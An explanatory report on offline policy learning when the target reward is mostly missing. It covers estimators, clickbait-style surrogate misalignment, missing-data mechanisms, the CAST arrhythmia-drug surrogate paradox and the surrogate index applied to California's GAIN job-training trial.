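# Secondary Signals as Surrogates for a Partly Observed Target Reward in Offline Policy Learning

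## A target reward that logged data only partly record

Offline policy learning is a branch of machine learning that works from records of past choices. A video site logs which thumbnail it showed each viewer and what the viewer did next, and a hospital keeps charts of treatments and outcomes. An analyst uses this logged data to look for a better rule for choosing, without trying anything out on new viewers or patients. The rule should maximise an outcome called the target reward, but in many real logs most rows lack it. These logs do hold plenty of secondary rewards, which are other outcomes of the same action. Clicks and early lab results are examples, and they arrive sooner or more often than the target reward. Analysts therefore use one secondary reward, or a combination of several, as a surrogate for the target reward. The surrogate may be misaligned, meaning that it ranks some actions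 differently from the target reward.

### The contextual bandit

The usual setting is the contextual bandit. In each round, the system observes a context $x$ (say, a viewer's country and viewing history), takes one action $a$ from a finite list, and receives a reward $r$ for that action. It does not observe the rewards other actions would have earned. Unlike in general reinforcement learning, an action does not affect later contexts.

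A policy $\pi(a\mid x)$ gives the probability of each action in each context, and the logging policy $\pi_0$ is the one that produced the log. Write $q(x,a)$ for the average reward of action $a$ in context $x$. The policy value is the average reward that a policy would obtain:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)$$

In the standard setting, every row of the log includes its reward. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) lists common cases where some rewards are missing. Streaming platforms want high ratings, but few viewers rate what they watch. An online shop wants conversions (purchases), which it sees only for products that someone clicked, and often only weeks later. A subscription service wants retention, which takes months to establish. In medicine the target may be survival, but if a trial ends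 while a patient is alive, the data show only that the patient lived at least that long, which statisticians call a censored outcome.

The target reward can be extremely scarce in logged data. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, asks some viewers whether they are satisfied with the video they are watching. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that this questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of the questionnaires shown get a click, which amounts to less than one answer per 10,000 views.

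### From a log to a policy

Suppose for now that no reward is missing. The plain average of $r$ over the log estimates the value of the logging policy, since that policy chose the actions. To estimate the value of some other policy, the analyst multiplies each reward by its importance weight, the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,\big/\,\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$$

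The subscript stands for inverse propensity scoring, the usual name for this method. It is right on average because of a cancellation, which *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies from logs, writes out line by line. Write $T(x)$ for the set of actions that the logging policy sometimes takes in context $x$, and $w(x,a)$ for the importance weight of action $a$ there. Such an action turns up in the log with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, and its weight divides by that same number, which leaves the new policy's probability:

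$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{a\in T(x)}q(x,a)\,w(x,a)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{a\in T(x)}q(x,a)\,\pi(a\mid x)$$

This equals $V(\pi)$ except for the restriction under the sum, which leaves out any action the logging policy never took, as if its reward were zero. If the outcome is a loss to be minimized, an untried action is therefore counted as having zero loss. So the method needs the logging policy to have given some probability to every action the new policy might take. As *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out, that condition fails whenever the logging policy was deterministic or the action did not yet exist. The condition is hard to meet with a large catalogue of films or songs, and *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that existing learning algorithms can fail catastrophically without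 it.

Even when the condition holds, the weights can be a nuisance. If the log contains an action in 1% of rows and the new policy always takes it, each of those rows carries a weight of 100, and a handful of them decide the estimate. The obvious alternative is to fit a model $\hat q(x,a)$ of the reward and average its predictions, the so-called direct method. That is much steadier, but any systematic error in the model goes straight into the answer. The doubly robust estimator joins the two:

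$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)+w_i\,\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy in context $x_i$. The second is the model's error on the logged action, multiplied by the importance weight. On average, the second term is zero if the model is right, whatever the weights are, and exactly corrects the model's error if the weights are right. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) also showed that when both are somewhat wrong, the bias is the average of the model's error times the relative error in the logging probabilities. For example, if the model is off by 0.05 and the probabilities are off by 10%, the bias is at most 0.005.

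They tested this on nine public classification datasets, which they turned into bandit logs by keeping the loss for one randomly chosen class per example and hiding the rest. The direct method was heavily biased, while the doubly robust estimates were unbiased and less noisy than those from importance weighting alone. The classifiers learned from the doubly robust estimates were also better.

Learning is the step after estimation. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes the prevailing recipe as designing an estimator of the policy value and then maximising it. The usual way to maximise is gradient ascent. Give the policy adjustable parameters $\theta$. In the formula for $V$ only $\pi_\theta$ depends on them, and since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

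$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

The gradient is also an average under the new policy, so the algorithm can estimate it from the log with the same importance weights. It then adds a small multiple of the estimated gradient to $\theta$, recomputes the weights and repeats.

Suppose a site shows thumbnail A or thumbnail B for the same video, each with probability one half. A satisfies 10% of the people who see it, and B satisfies 14%. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and it shows B with probability $\pi_\theta(B)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$, the derivative of the log-probability is $+\tfrac12$ for B and $-\tfrac12$ for A, so the gradient is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot0.14-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot0.10=0.01$. Because the gradient is positive, $\theta$ increases, and after many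 steps the policy shows B almost always.

### Ratings or clicks

Now let most of the satisfaction data go missing. Let $o_i$ be 1 if row $i$ has its target reward and 0 if not, let $p_i$ be the observation probability of that row, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of its action. Takehi and colleagues set out two simple ways to go on. One keeps only the rows with a target reward and scales them up; the other replaces the target reward on every row with a surrogate $F(s_i)$, some function of the secondary rewards $s_i$:

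$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{o_i}{p_i}\,w_i\,r_i\,g_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,F(s_i)\,g_i$$

The left-hand estimate is right on average if the observation probabilities are right, but it discards most of the log, so it is noisy. The right-hand estimate uses the whole log and is much more precise, but it estimates the average of $F(s)$, which may not match the target reward. Choosing between them trades variance against bias, and the thumbnails show how large each can be.

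The log has 1,000 rows for each thumbnail, and every row records whether the person clicked. The site asked a random 20% of these people whether they were satisfied, and everyone asked answered, so each thumbnail has 200 satisfaction ratings.

| | Thumbnail A | Thumbnail B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the log | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rows with a rating | 200 | 200 |
| Satisfied (target reward) | 10% | 14% |
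| Clicked, first case | 30% | 20% |
| Clicked, second case | 20% | 30% |

With ratings alone, the analyst compares about 20 satisfied people out of 200 with about 28 out of 200. The true difference in satisfaction rates is 0.04, and the standard error of the estimated difference is $\sqrt{0.10\cdot0.90/200+0.14\cdot0.86/200}\approx0.032$. The true difference is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors from zero, and thumbnail A comes out ahead by chance in about 11% of such logs.

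In the first case A is the clickbait. The click rates differ by 0.10, more than five times the standard error of 0.019, so an analyst who goes by clicks will choose A almost every time. With click rates in place of satisfaction, the gradient at $\theta=0$ is $-0.025$, which has the wrong sign and is larger in magnitude than the true gradient. Compared with always choosing the better item, choosing by ratings leads to an average of about 4 fewer satisfied people per 1,000 showings, and choosing by clicks leads to 40 fewer.

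If the two click rates are swapped, clicks become the more reliable way to choose between the thumbnails. B now has the higher click rate, and the chance of choosing wrongly by clicks is about one in ten million, while the ratings are still wrong 11% of the time. Clicks are still a poor surrogate for satisfaction. The surrogate estimate for B is 30%, but its true satisfaction rate is 14%, and the estimated gap between the thumbnails is 0.10 when the true gap is 0.04. These errors don't affect the choice between thumbnails, because the order is right, but they would badly mislead an analyst who needed the policy value itself, for instance to decide whether either thumbnail is worth its cost.

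More data reduces only the errors caused by noise. With ten times as many rows, the ratings give the wrong result in about one in 20,000 logs, but in the first case the clicks are even more certain to give the wrong result than before.

The clickbait case is realistic. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a help page for video makers, says that the site picks the winner of a thumbnail test by watch time, and warns that outside tools that use click-through rate may pick a different winner. Watch time is also a surrogate for satisfaction, though presumably a better one than click-through rate.

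With a random fifth of the rows rated, the analyst can test which case applies by checking whether clicks and ratings agree on the order. Takehi and colleagues call it untestable whether $F(s)$ describes the target reward accurately, which is true of a log with no target rewards but too strong here. The check is still subject to the noise in the ratings, and when target rewards are scarce enough to make a surrogate attractive, there are usually too few to check the surrogate well. In the first case, for example, a conventional 5% significance test on the 400 ratings would establish B's lead only about 23% of the time.

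A middle course is to predict the target reward from the surrogate, then correct the prediction using the observed target rewards. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) takes only the first step. Most users never replied when the bot asked whether their problem was solved, so the developers fitted a model on those who did, using signals such as a click on "None of the above", and used it to fill in the missing rewards. Training on the filled-in reward gave better results on held-out data than training on the sparse real one. This is fair evidence for surrogates, though such a held-out test can only include users who replied.

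The other half is the correction. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, treat surrogates as supplements to the target outcome and not as replacements for it. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, use the same device for a system that learns as it goes, sees the surrogate free of charge and then decides whether to pay for the target reward. With $h$ for the prediction from context, action and surrogate, each row contributes

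$$h_i+\frac{o_i}{p_i}\,(r_i-h_i)$$

Since $o_i/p_i$ averages to one, the $h_i$ terms cancel in the mean, which equals that of the target reward however bad the prediction is. A good prediction only reduces the noise. If everyone who was satisfied in the clickbait case had clicked, a third of clicks on A and 70% of clicks on B would come from satisfied users. With these rates as the predictions for clicks, the error rate falls from 11% to about 6%. Clicks therefore improve the choice when they supplement ratings, even though they would ruin it if they replaced them. According to Kallus and Mao's analysis, the gain is largest when many rows lack the target outcome and the surrogate predicts a good deal about it that the context does not. HyPeR, a hybrid method by Takehi and colleagues, builds on the same correction.

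### Why a reward is missing

So far, chance alone has decided which rows have ratings. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) sets out the standard distinctions. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of seeing a value doesn't depend on any of the data. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on observed data, such as the context. They are not missing at random if it depends on the missing value itself.

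Ratings tend to be of the last kind. Marlin and colleagues surveyed 5,400 users of Yahoo!'s LaunchCast internet radio in 2006, and 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The researchers then asked users to rate ten randomly chosen songs. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than among the ratings the same users had volunteered. Some of that gap may exist because the station plays songs people like, and the researchers acknowledge that the gap alone is not proof. Together with the survey, however, it strongly suggests that users' opinions affect which songs they rate.

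Whether this harms a decision depends on how the missingness differs between actions. Say that satisfied people answer 30% of the time and everyone else 10%, for both thumbnails. The ratings then show 25% satisfied for A and 33% for B, which are far too high but in the right order. The order can flip only if the pattern differs by thumbnail, which can easily happen. Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou's question appears only after seven seconds of viewing or half of the video. Suppose instead that satisfied and dissatisfied people who see such a question answer at the same rate, but half of the people whom A disappoints leave before it appears. A now collects 20 satisfied and 90 dissatisfied answers, or 18% satisfied, against B's 28 and 172, or 14%. A, the clickbait, now has the higher rating even though no surrogate is involved, and more data of the same kind would make the analyst more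 confident in the wrong ranking.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) tested this problem on a film-rating dataset with every entry filled in. The experimenters revealed about 5% of the ratings, favouring high ones, and scored several sets of predictions against them. One set wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star films and had a true average error of 0.102. Another did the same for some four-star films and had a true average error of 0.026. Averaging the errors over only the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the order. Dividing each visible error by the probability that its rating would be revealed recovered 0.102 and 0.026. The experimenters had set those probabilities themselves, but an analyst with an ordinary log has to estimate them.

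Censoring biases estimates downward if an analyst treats the last day of observation as the day the customer left or the patient died. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, show that this affects both importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator. For example, if 80% of customers stay past six months and the company has followed 70% of them that long, the naive estimate of the share who stay is 56%. A newer offer, with a shorter follow-up, will look worse than an old one for that reason alone. Their correction is to divide by the probability of still being under observation, which works if, for a given context and action, the time when observation ends is independent of how long the person would have stayed.

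Estimating the average reward is harder when the reward's value is related to whether it is recorded. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, describe patients who skip a quality-of-life questionnaire because they feel worse, and large purchases that are missing from marketing data because the buyer clicked on a phone and paid on a computer. They can recover the average reward from later outcomes, such as lab results, but only by assuming that those outcomes have no further link to whether the reward went missing. Takehi and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the probability of observing the reward depends only on the context. This does not fit their own online shop example, where a purchase is visible only after a click.

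Researchers can seldom settle such questions from the log alone. The assumption that a variable does not influence its own missingness is often untestable, according to *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022). Researchers can instead collect target rewards for a random selection of rows, as Marlin and colleagues did with their ten songs. The observation probabilities are then known if the people selected reply, but at Kuaishou more than 98% of the questionnaires get no clicks.

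## Heart-rhythm drugs and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers faced the clickbait problem long before video sites did. According to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, trials that record how patients feel, function or survive are expensive, which gives researchers a powerful incentive to find smaller and shorter designs. These may measure blood pressure or tumour size instead. In this report's terms, the treatment is the action and survival is the target reward. Heart-rhythm drugs improved the surrogate, but a randomised trial that counted deaths showed that more patients died on them.

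### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began, more than 400,000 people in the United States died suddenly each year, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the official trial record. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had ventricular premature beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Doctors often treated these beats with drugs (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*), but nobody knew whether stopping the beats also prevented the deaths.

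According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), every patient had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Before randomisation, doctors tried the study drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on the patients and checked the results with a portable heart monitor. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and one of the drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%). The investigators randomised only these patients to a drug or a placebo. This design favoured the surrogate, because every patient in the comparison had already responded to treatment.

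On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data. An editorial from that year, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, records the board's surprise. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, and the investigators stopped both drugs. Echt and colleagues later published the final count:

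| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent. Other secondary outcomes would not have revealed the danger either, because fainting, heart failure and nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. Echt and colleagues could not explain how the drugs had caused the deaths.

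A second trial continued to test moricizine, but it also ended early. According to a later account of both trials, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, too many cardiac deaths occurred in the first two weeks on the drug, and a long-term benefit was unlikely.

The number of deaths outside the trial is much less certain. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites over 50,000 deaths from flecainide. Any such figure extrapolates from the trial to everyone who took the drug, and the *Preliminary report* did not establish whether its results applied to other kinds of patient.

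### Prentice's criterion

In the same month that the safety board met, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a stricter definition of a surrogate. Other researchers were content with a measurement that correlated well with the true outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, wanted to reserve the word for a measurement where a test of "the treatment does not affect the surrogate" is also a valid test of "the treatment does not affect the outcome". To make this checkable, he required that among patients with the same surrogate history, the death rate should not depend on the treatment. Leaving out the time dimension, with $a$ for the treatment, $s$ for the surrogate and $r$ for the outcome:

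$$\Pr(r\mid s,a)=\Pr(r\mid s)$$

The surrogate must also predict the outcome to some extent, and its changes must not cancel out exactly in their effect on average risk. Under this equation, a treatment that leaves the surrogate alone must leave the death rate alone too. (The surrogacy assumption used in economics is the same equation with the context added.)

A surrogate can correlate perfectly with health among patients on the same treatment and still fail Prentice's equation, which compares patients who have the same surrogate value under different treatments. Suppose a patient with surrogate value $s$ has a health score of exactly $s$ without a drug and $s-3$ with it. The correlation is then perfect in both groups. But if the drug also raises $s$ by 2 points in everyone, it lowers everyone's health by 1 point.

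A measurement is therefore a valid surrogate only for a given set of treatments. Prentice thought that blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing one blood pressure drug with another, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival if one of the treatments is toxic enough to kill. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates, partly because of the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

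### A drug that improves the surrogate and kills

A hypothetical drug shows how this can happen. It suppresses arrhythmia in most patients, but its toxicity raises everyone's risk of death by 4 percentage points.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia suppressed | 20% | 80% |
| Death rate if suppressed | 2% | 6% |
| Death rate if not suppressed | 5% | 9% |
| Overall death rate | 4.4% | 6.6% |

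An analyst who knows the death rates of untreated patients, and sees that the drug suppresses arrhythmia in 80%, would predict a death rate of $0.8\cdot2\%+0.2\cdot5\%=2.6\%$. The true rate is 6.6%. Suppression rises by 60 points and is worth 3 points of risk, so the change in the death rate is

$$-0.6\cdot 3+4=+2.2\ \text{percentage points}$$

The drug would break even with a toxicity of 1.8 points.

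The correlation between suppression and survival does not reveal the problem. Suppressed patients die less often than unsuppressed patients in both groups, and also when the analyst pools two groups of equal size (5.2% against 5.8%). Checking Prentice's criterion does reveal it, because suppressed patients die at a rate of 2% without the drug and 6% with it. But that check requires data on deaths among treated patients, which the surrogate was meant to save the analyst from waiting for.

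### Two other causes

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In their version, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps the outcome on average, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy Prentice's criterion or some later alternatives to it. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts that VanderWeele (2013) extended the warning to surrogates that are only associated with better outcomes. The simplest cause is toxicity, where the drug harms survival directly rather than through the surrogate. But a drug can also produce the paradox without any direct effect.

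The surrogate paradox can arise when the surrogate and the outcome share a cause. Suppose that half of all patients have badly scarred hearts, and that scarring both disturbs the heartbeat and raises the risk of death. A regular heartbeat occurs in 10% of the patients with bad scarring and 90% of the others. Suppose also that a regular heartbeat is slightly harmful. Patients with bad scarring have a death rate of 8% if their heartbeat is regular and 7% if it isn't, and for the other patients the rates are 2% and 1%. Overall, patients with a regular heartbeat still die less often (2.6% against 6.4%), because most of them have healthier hearts. A drug that made every heartbeat regular, and did nothing else, would raise the overall death rate from 4.5% to 5%.

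The paradox can also arise when a drug moves the surrogate in different people from those whose survival depends on it. Chen and colleagues constructed an example about antiarrhythmic drugs, which Yin and colleagues reproduce. There are two kinds of patient, here labelled robust and fragile, and the drug affects survival only by way of suppression:

| | Robust (70%) | Fragile (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
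| Suppressed without the drug | 2% | 98% | 31% |
| Suppressed with the drug | 99% | 79% | 93% |
| Survival if not suppressed | 98% | 0% | |
| Survival if suppressed | 99% | 98% | |
| Survival without the drug | 98.0% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Survival with the drug | 99.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% |

The drug raises suppression by 62 points, and suppression raises survival by 30 points on average, yet survival falls by 5 points. Almost all of the extra suppression occurs in robust patients, who hardly need it, while some fragile patients lose the suppression that was keeping them alive. These numbers are deliberately extreme, and nothing suggests that the real drugs worked this way. The trial randomised only patients who had already shown suppression on a drug, so a direct toxic effect seems a likelier explanation for the real result.

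A policy based on the surrogate can still work well here if doctors can tell robust patients from fragile ones. Choosing the option that gives each group more suppression means treating only the robust patients, and 98.1% of all patients would then survive, more than if doctors treated everyone or no one. This works because suppression ranks the two options correctly within each group, even though it ranks them wrongly on average. Recording which patients are robust would not help with the toxic drug, which improves the surrogate but is worse for everyone.

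### Conditions that rule the paradox out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists a set of conditions that together exclude the paradox. With higher values better for both surrogate and outcome, they are:

- Under either treatment, patients with higher surrogate values have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, so that the share of patients above any given threshold is at least as large as without it.
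- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do no worse than untreated ones.

The proof takes one line. Write $m_1(s)$ and $m_0(s)$ for the average outcome of treated and untreated patients with surrogate value $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_0$ for averages over the surrogate values of each group. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_1[m_1(s)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_1[m_0(s)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_0[m_0(s)]$$

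The left-hand inequality holds because treated patients do no worse than untreated patients at any given $s$. The right-hand inequality holds because the treatment shifts $s$ upwards and higher values of $s$ go with better outcomes.

All three examples break the same condition, because some treated patients do worse than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. With the toxic drug, the death rate among suppressed patients rises from 2% to 6%. In the scarring example, the death rate among patients with a regular heartbeat rises from 2.6% to 5%. In Chen and colleagues' example, 97% of unsuppressed patients survive without the drug and only 10% with it, even though the drug has no direct effect. This happens because nearly all unsuppressed patients are robust when nobody takes the drug, while about 90% are fragile when everybody does. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the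 same surrogate value can therefore reveal the danger, but it does not identify the cause.

The conditions are stricter than necessary. If the toxic drug added only 1 point of risk, it would still break the third condition, but it would reduce the death rate from 4.4% to 3.6%. A more serious problem is that researchers can check the conditions only in an earlier study that recorded the outcome, as *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out. To apply the result to a new study, they must assume that the relation between surrogate and outcome has not changed.

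Yin and colleagues need no outcomes for treated patients at all. They use the outcomes of untreated patients from an earlier study, the surrogate values of both groups from the new trial, and an estimate of $\gamma$, the average causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome. If the treatment has no direct effect, and surrogate and outcome each take the values 0 and 1, the paradox is impossible when

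$$\gamma>\min\big\{\,2P_0(r{=}1,s{=}1)+P_0(r{=}0,s{=}0),\;\;P_1(s{=}0)+P_0(r{=}1,s{=}1)\,\big\}$$

where $P_0$ refers to untreated patients and $P_1$ to treated ones. When the inequality fails, some population with the paradox would produce exactly the same data, so no cleverer analysis of those data could rule it out. In the robust-and-fragile example, the right-hand side is 0.37 and $\gamma$ is 0.30, so the test correctly refuses to give the all-clear. It is a demanding test, though: knowing that the surrogate helps is not enough, and the effect has to be large. Researchers also have to learn $\gamma$ from somewhere, which is hard when the only way to change the surrogate is with a drug that may do other things as well. Yin and colleagues do extend the method to treatments with direct effects.

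### Surrogates that have served medicine well

Doctors have rightly kept using surrogates despite this. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood responds to treatment within weeks, so trials that measured it got effective drug combinations to patients years sooner than trials that waited for deaths would have. Blood pressure has also been a good guide to stroke risk, and Yin and colleagues note that many countries may approve drugs based on it.

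Cholesterol has a mixed record as a surrogate, much as one would expect from Prentice's argument. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent deaths, but Yin and colleagues cite research in which earlier cholesterol-lowering drugs increased overall mortality. In a randomised trial, hormone therapy after menopause also lowered cholesterol but increased heart disease. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) likewise treats a surrogate's reliability as specific to the setting where it is used.

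Regulators have built caution about surrogates into their rules. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a validated surrogate, such as blood pressure, as grounds for ordinary approval. If a surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, the agency can grant accelerated approval, and the company generally has to run further trials to confirm the benefit.

To validate a surrogate, statisticians often gather many past trials and check whether the treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. This is much better evidence than a correlation across individual patients, because a trial like the one on heart-rhythm drugs would stand out. But the evidence covers only past treatments, and a new drug may be toxic in a way they were not.

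Another approach, due to Frangakis and Rubin, groups patients by the surrogate values they would have under each treatment. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for licensing and reimbursement, one requirement of this approach is that a treatment affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it affects. The toxic drug fails this requirement because it also harms patients who would have had no arrhythmia anyway. The robust-and-fragile example meets the requirement but still produces the paradox. Researchers also can't observe which group a patient belongs to, because each patient receives only one of the treatments.

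*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) treats the paradox as possible under any validation method. Recent work therefore tries to measure how much could change before a surrogate leads to the wrong conclusion. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* does this by letting the relation between surrogate and outcome differ between the old study and the new one. *A Distributionally Robust Framework* looks for a function of the surrogates that stays aligned with the treatment's effect on the outcome across a range of possible populations. For the made-up drug, the margin is 1.8 points of toxicity, the level at which it breaks even. Deciding how much toxicity is plausible in a new drug is harder and requires more than measurements of the surrogate.

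## Job training in California and the surrogate index

Economists who evaluate job training or schooling face the same problem as the researchers who tested heart-rhythm drugs, and usually wait longer for the outcome they care about. Measuring whether a programme keeps people in work for a decade takes ten years, but employment records for the first year or two are available much sooner. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine many such early outcomes into a single prediction of the long-term outcome, then estimate the programme's effect on that prediction. They tested the method on a Californian job training programme for welfare recipients, for which nine years of employment records already existed, so they could compare their estimate with the actual long-term effect.

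### Filling in the missing outcome

The method needs two datasets, each with a different column missing:

| | Context | Action | Surrogates | Target reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New experiment | yes | yes | yes | missing |
| Historical data | yes | missing | yes | yes |

The analyst uses the historical data to fit a model that predicts the target reward from the surrogates and the context. The prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst then computes this index for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's.

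Suppose an experiment with smaller classes raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and the target is high school graduation, which is years away. In the historical data, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 1 percentage point higher for each extra reading point. The estimated effect on graduation is then $4\cdot0.5+2\cdot1=4$ percentage points. The historical data determine the weight of each score, so nobody has to guess whether reading matters more than maths.

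Three assumptions make this estimate correct on average:

- **Unconfoundedness:** within each context, who gets the treatment in the experiment is unrelated to how people would fare with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** Prentice's equation holds within each context, so among people in the experiment with the same surrogates and context, the target reward has the same distribution whether or not they were treated.
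- **Comparability:** among people with the same surrogates and context, the target reward has the same distribution in the historical data as in the experiment.

The historical data must also contain people with every combination of surrogates and context that occurs in the experiment.

To see what each assumption does, take the treatment group of a randomised experiment and write $\mathbb{E}_1$ for an average over its members. Let $m_1(s,x)$ be the average target reward of treated people with surrogates $s$ and context $x$. Let $m_N(s,x)$ be the same average over everyone in the new experiment, and $m_H(s,x)$ over everyone in the historical data, which is the surrogate index. Then

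$$\mathbb{E}_1[r]=\mathbb{E}_1[m_1(s,x)]=\mathbb{E}_1[m_N(s,x)]=\mathbb{E}_1[m_H(s,x)]$$

Surrogacy allows the step from $m_1$ to $m_N$, and comparability allows the step from $m_N$ to $m_H$. The same steps work for the control group, and the difference between the two averages is the effect.

Athey and colleagues recommend using many surrogates, because a treatment can work through several channels and each surrogate may capture only one. In one of their examples, which resembles the clickbait thumbnail, an index is built on clicks alone, using historical data from informative advertisements. This index would predict too many sales for a clickbait advertisement. Adding time spent on the website should reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake tend to leave quickly.

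### Thirty-six quarters in Riverside

Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of the programme in six Californian counties. Riverside County had 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. Staff there urged people to take any job they could find, while other counties put more effort into training.

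Athey and colleagues treated Riverside as the new experiment and set aside its long-term outcomes. They used the 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the historical data, leaving out the column that showed who had been in the programme. The target was the share of the 36 quarters after assignment in which a person had a job. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

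The actual records show that the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). The table compares this with the surrogate index estimate and with a simpler estimate, the effect on employment observed so far.

| Quarters of data | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
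| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

After six quarters, the simple approach gives nearly twice the true effect because the programme's benefit was large at first and then faded. The index corrects for this by crediting an early job only with the amount of later employment that such jobs usually led to in the other counties. It is similarly accurate for earnings. The true effect was \$249 a quarter, and the six-quarter index gives \$239, while the simple approach, which uses earnings so far, gives \$327.

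This is an impressive result, since an analyst could have had a good answer after 18 months instead of nine years. But Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the nine-year result. An analyst working at the time would have seen the estimate rise from 1.1 to 6.1 with no way of knowing where it would stop. The standard errors would not have helped, because they measure noise and not the error from missing surrogates. The one-quarter estimate has the smallest standard error, 0.3 points, but is off by 5.3 points.

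(With all 36 quarters as surrogates, the index should equal the measured effect exactly, because the surrogates then include the outcome itself. The reported figure is 5.8, and Athey and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

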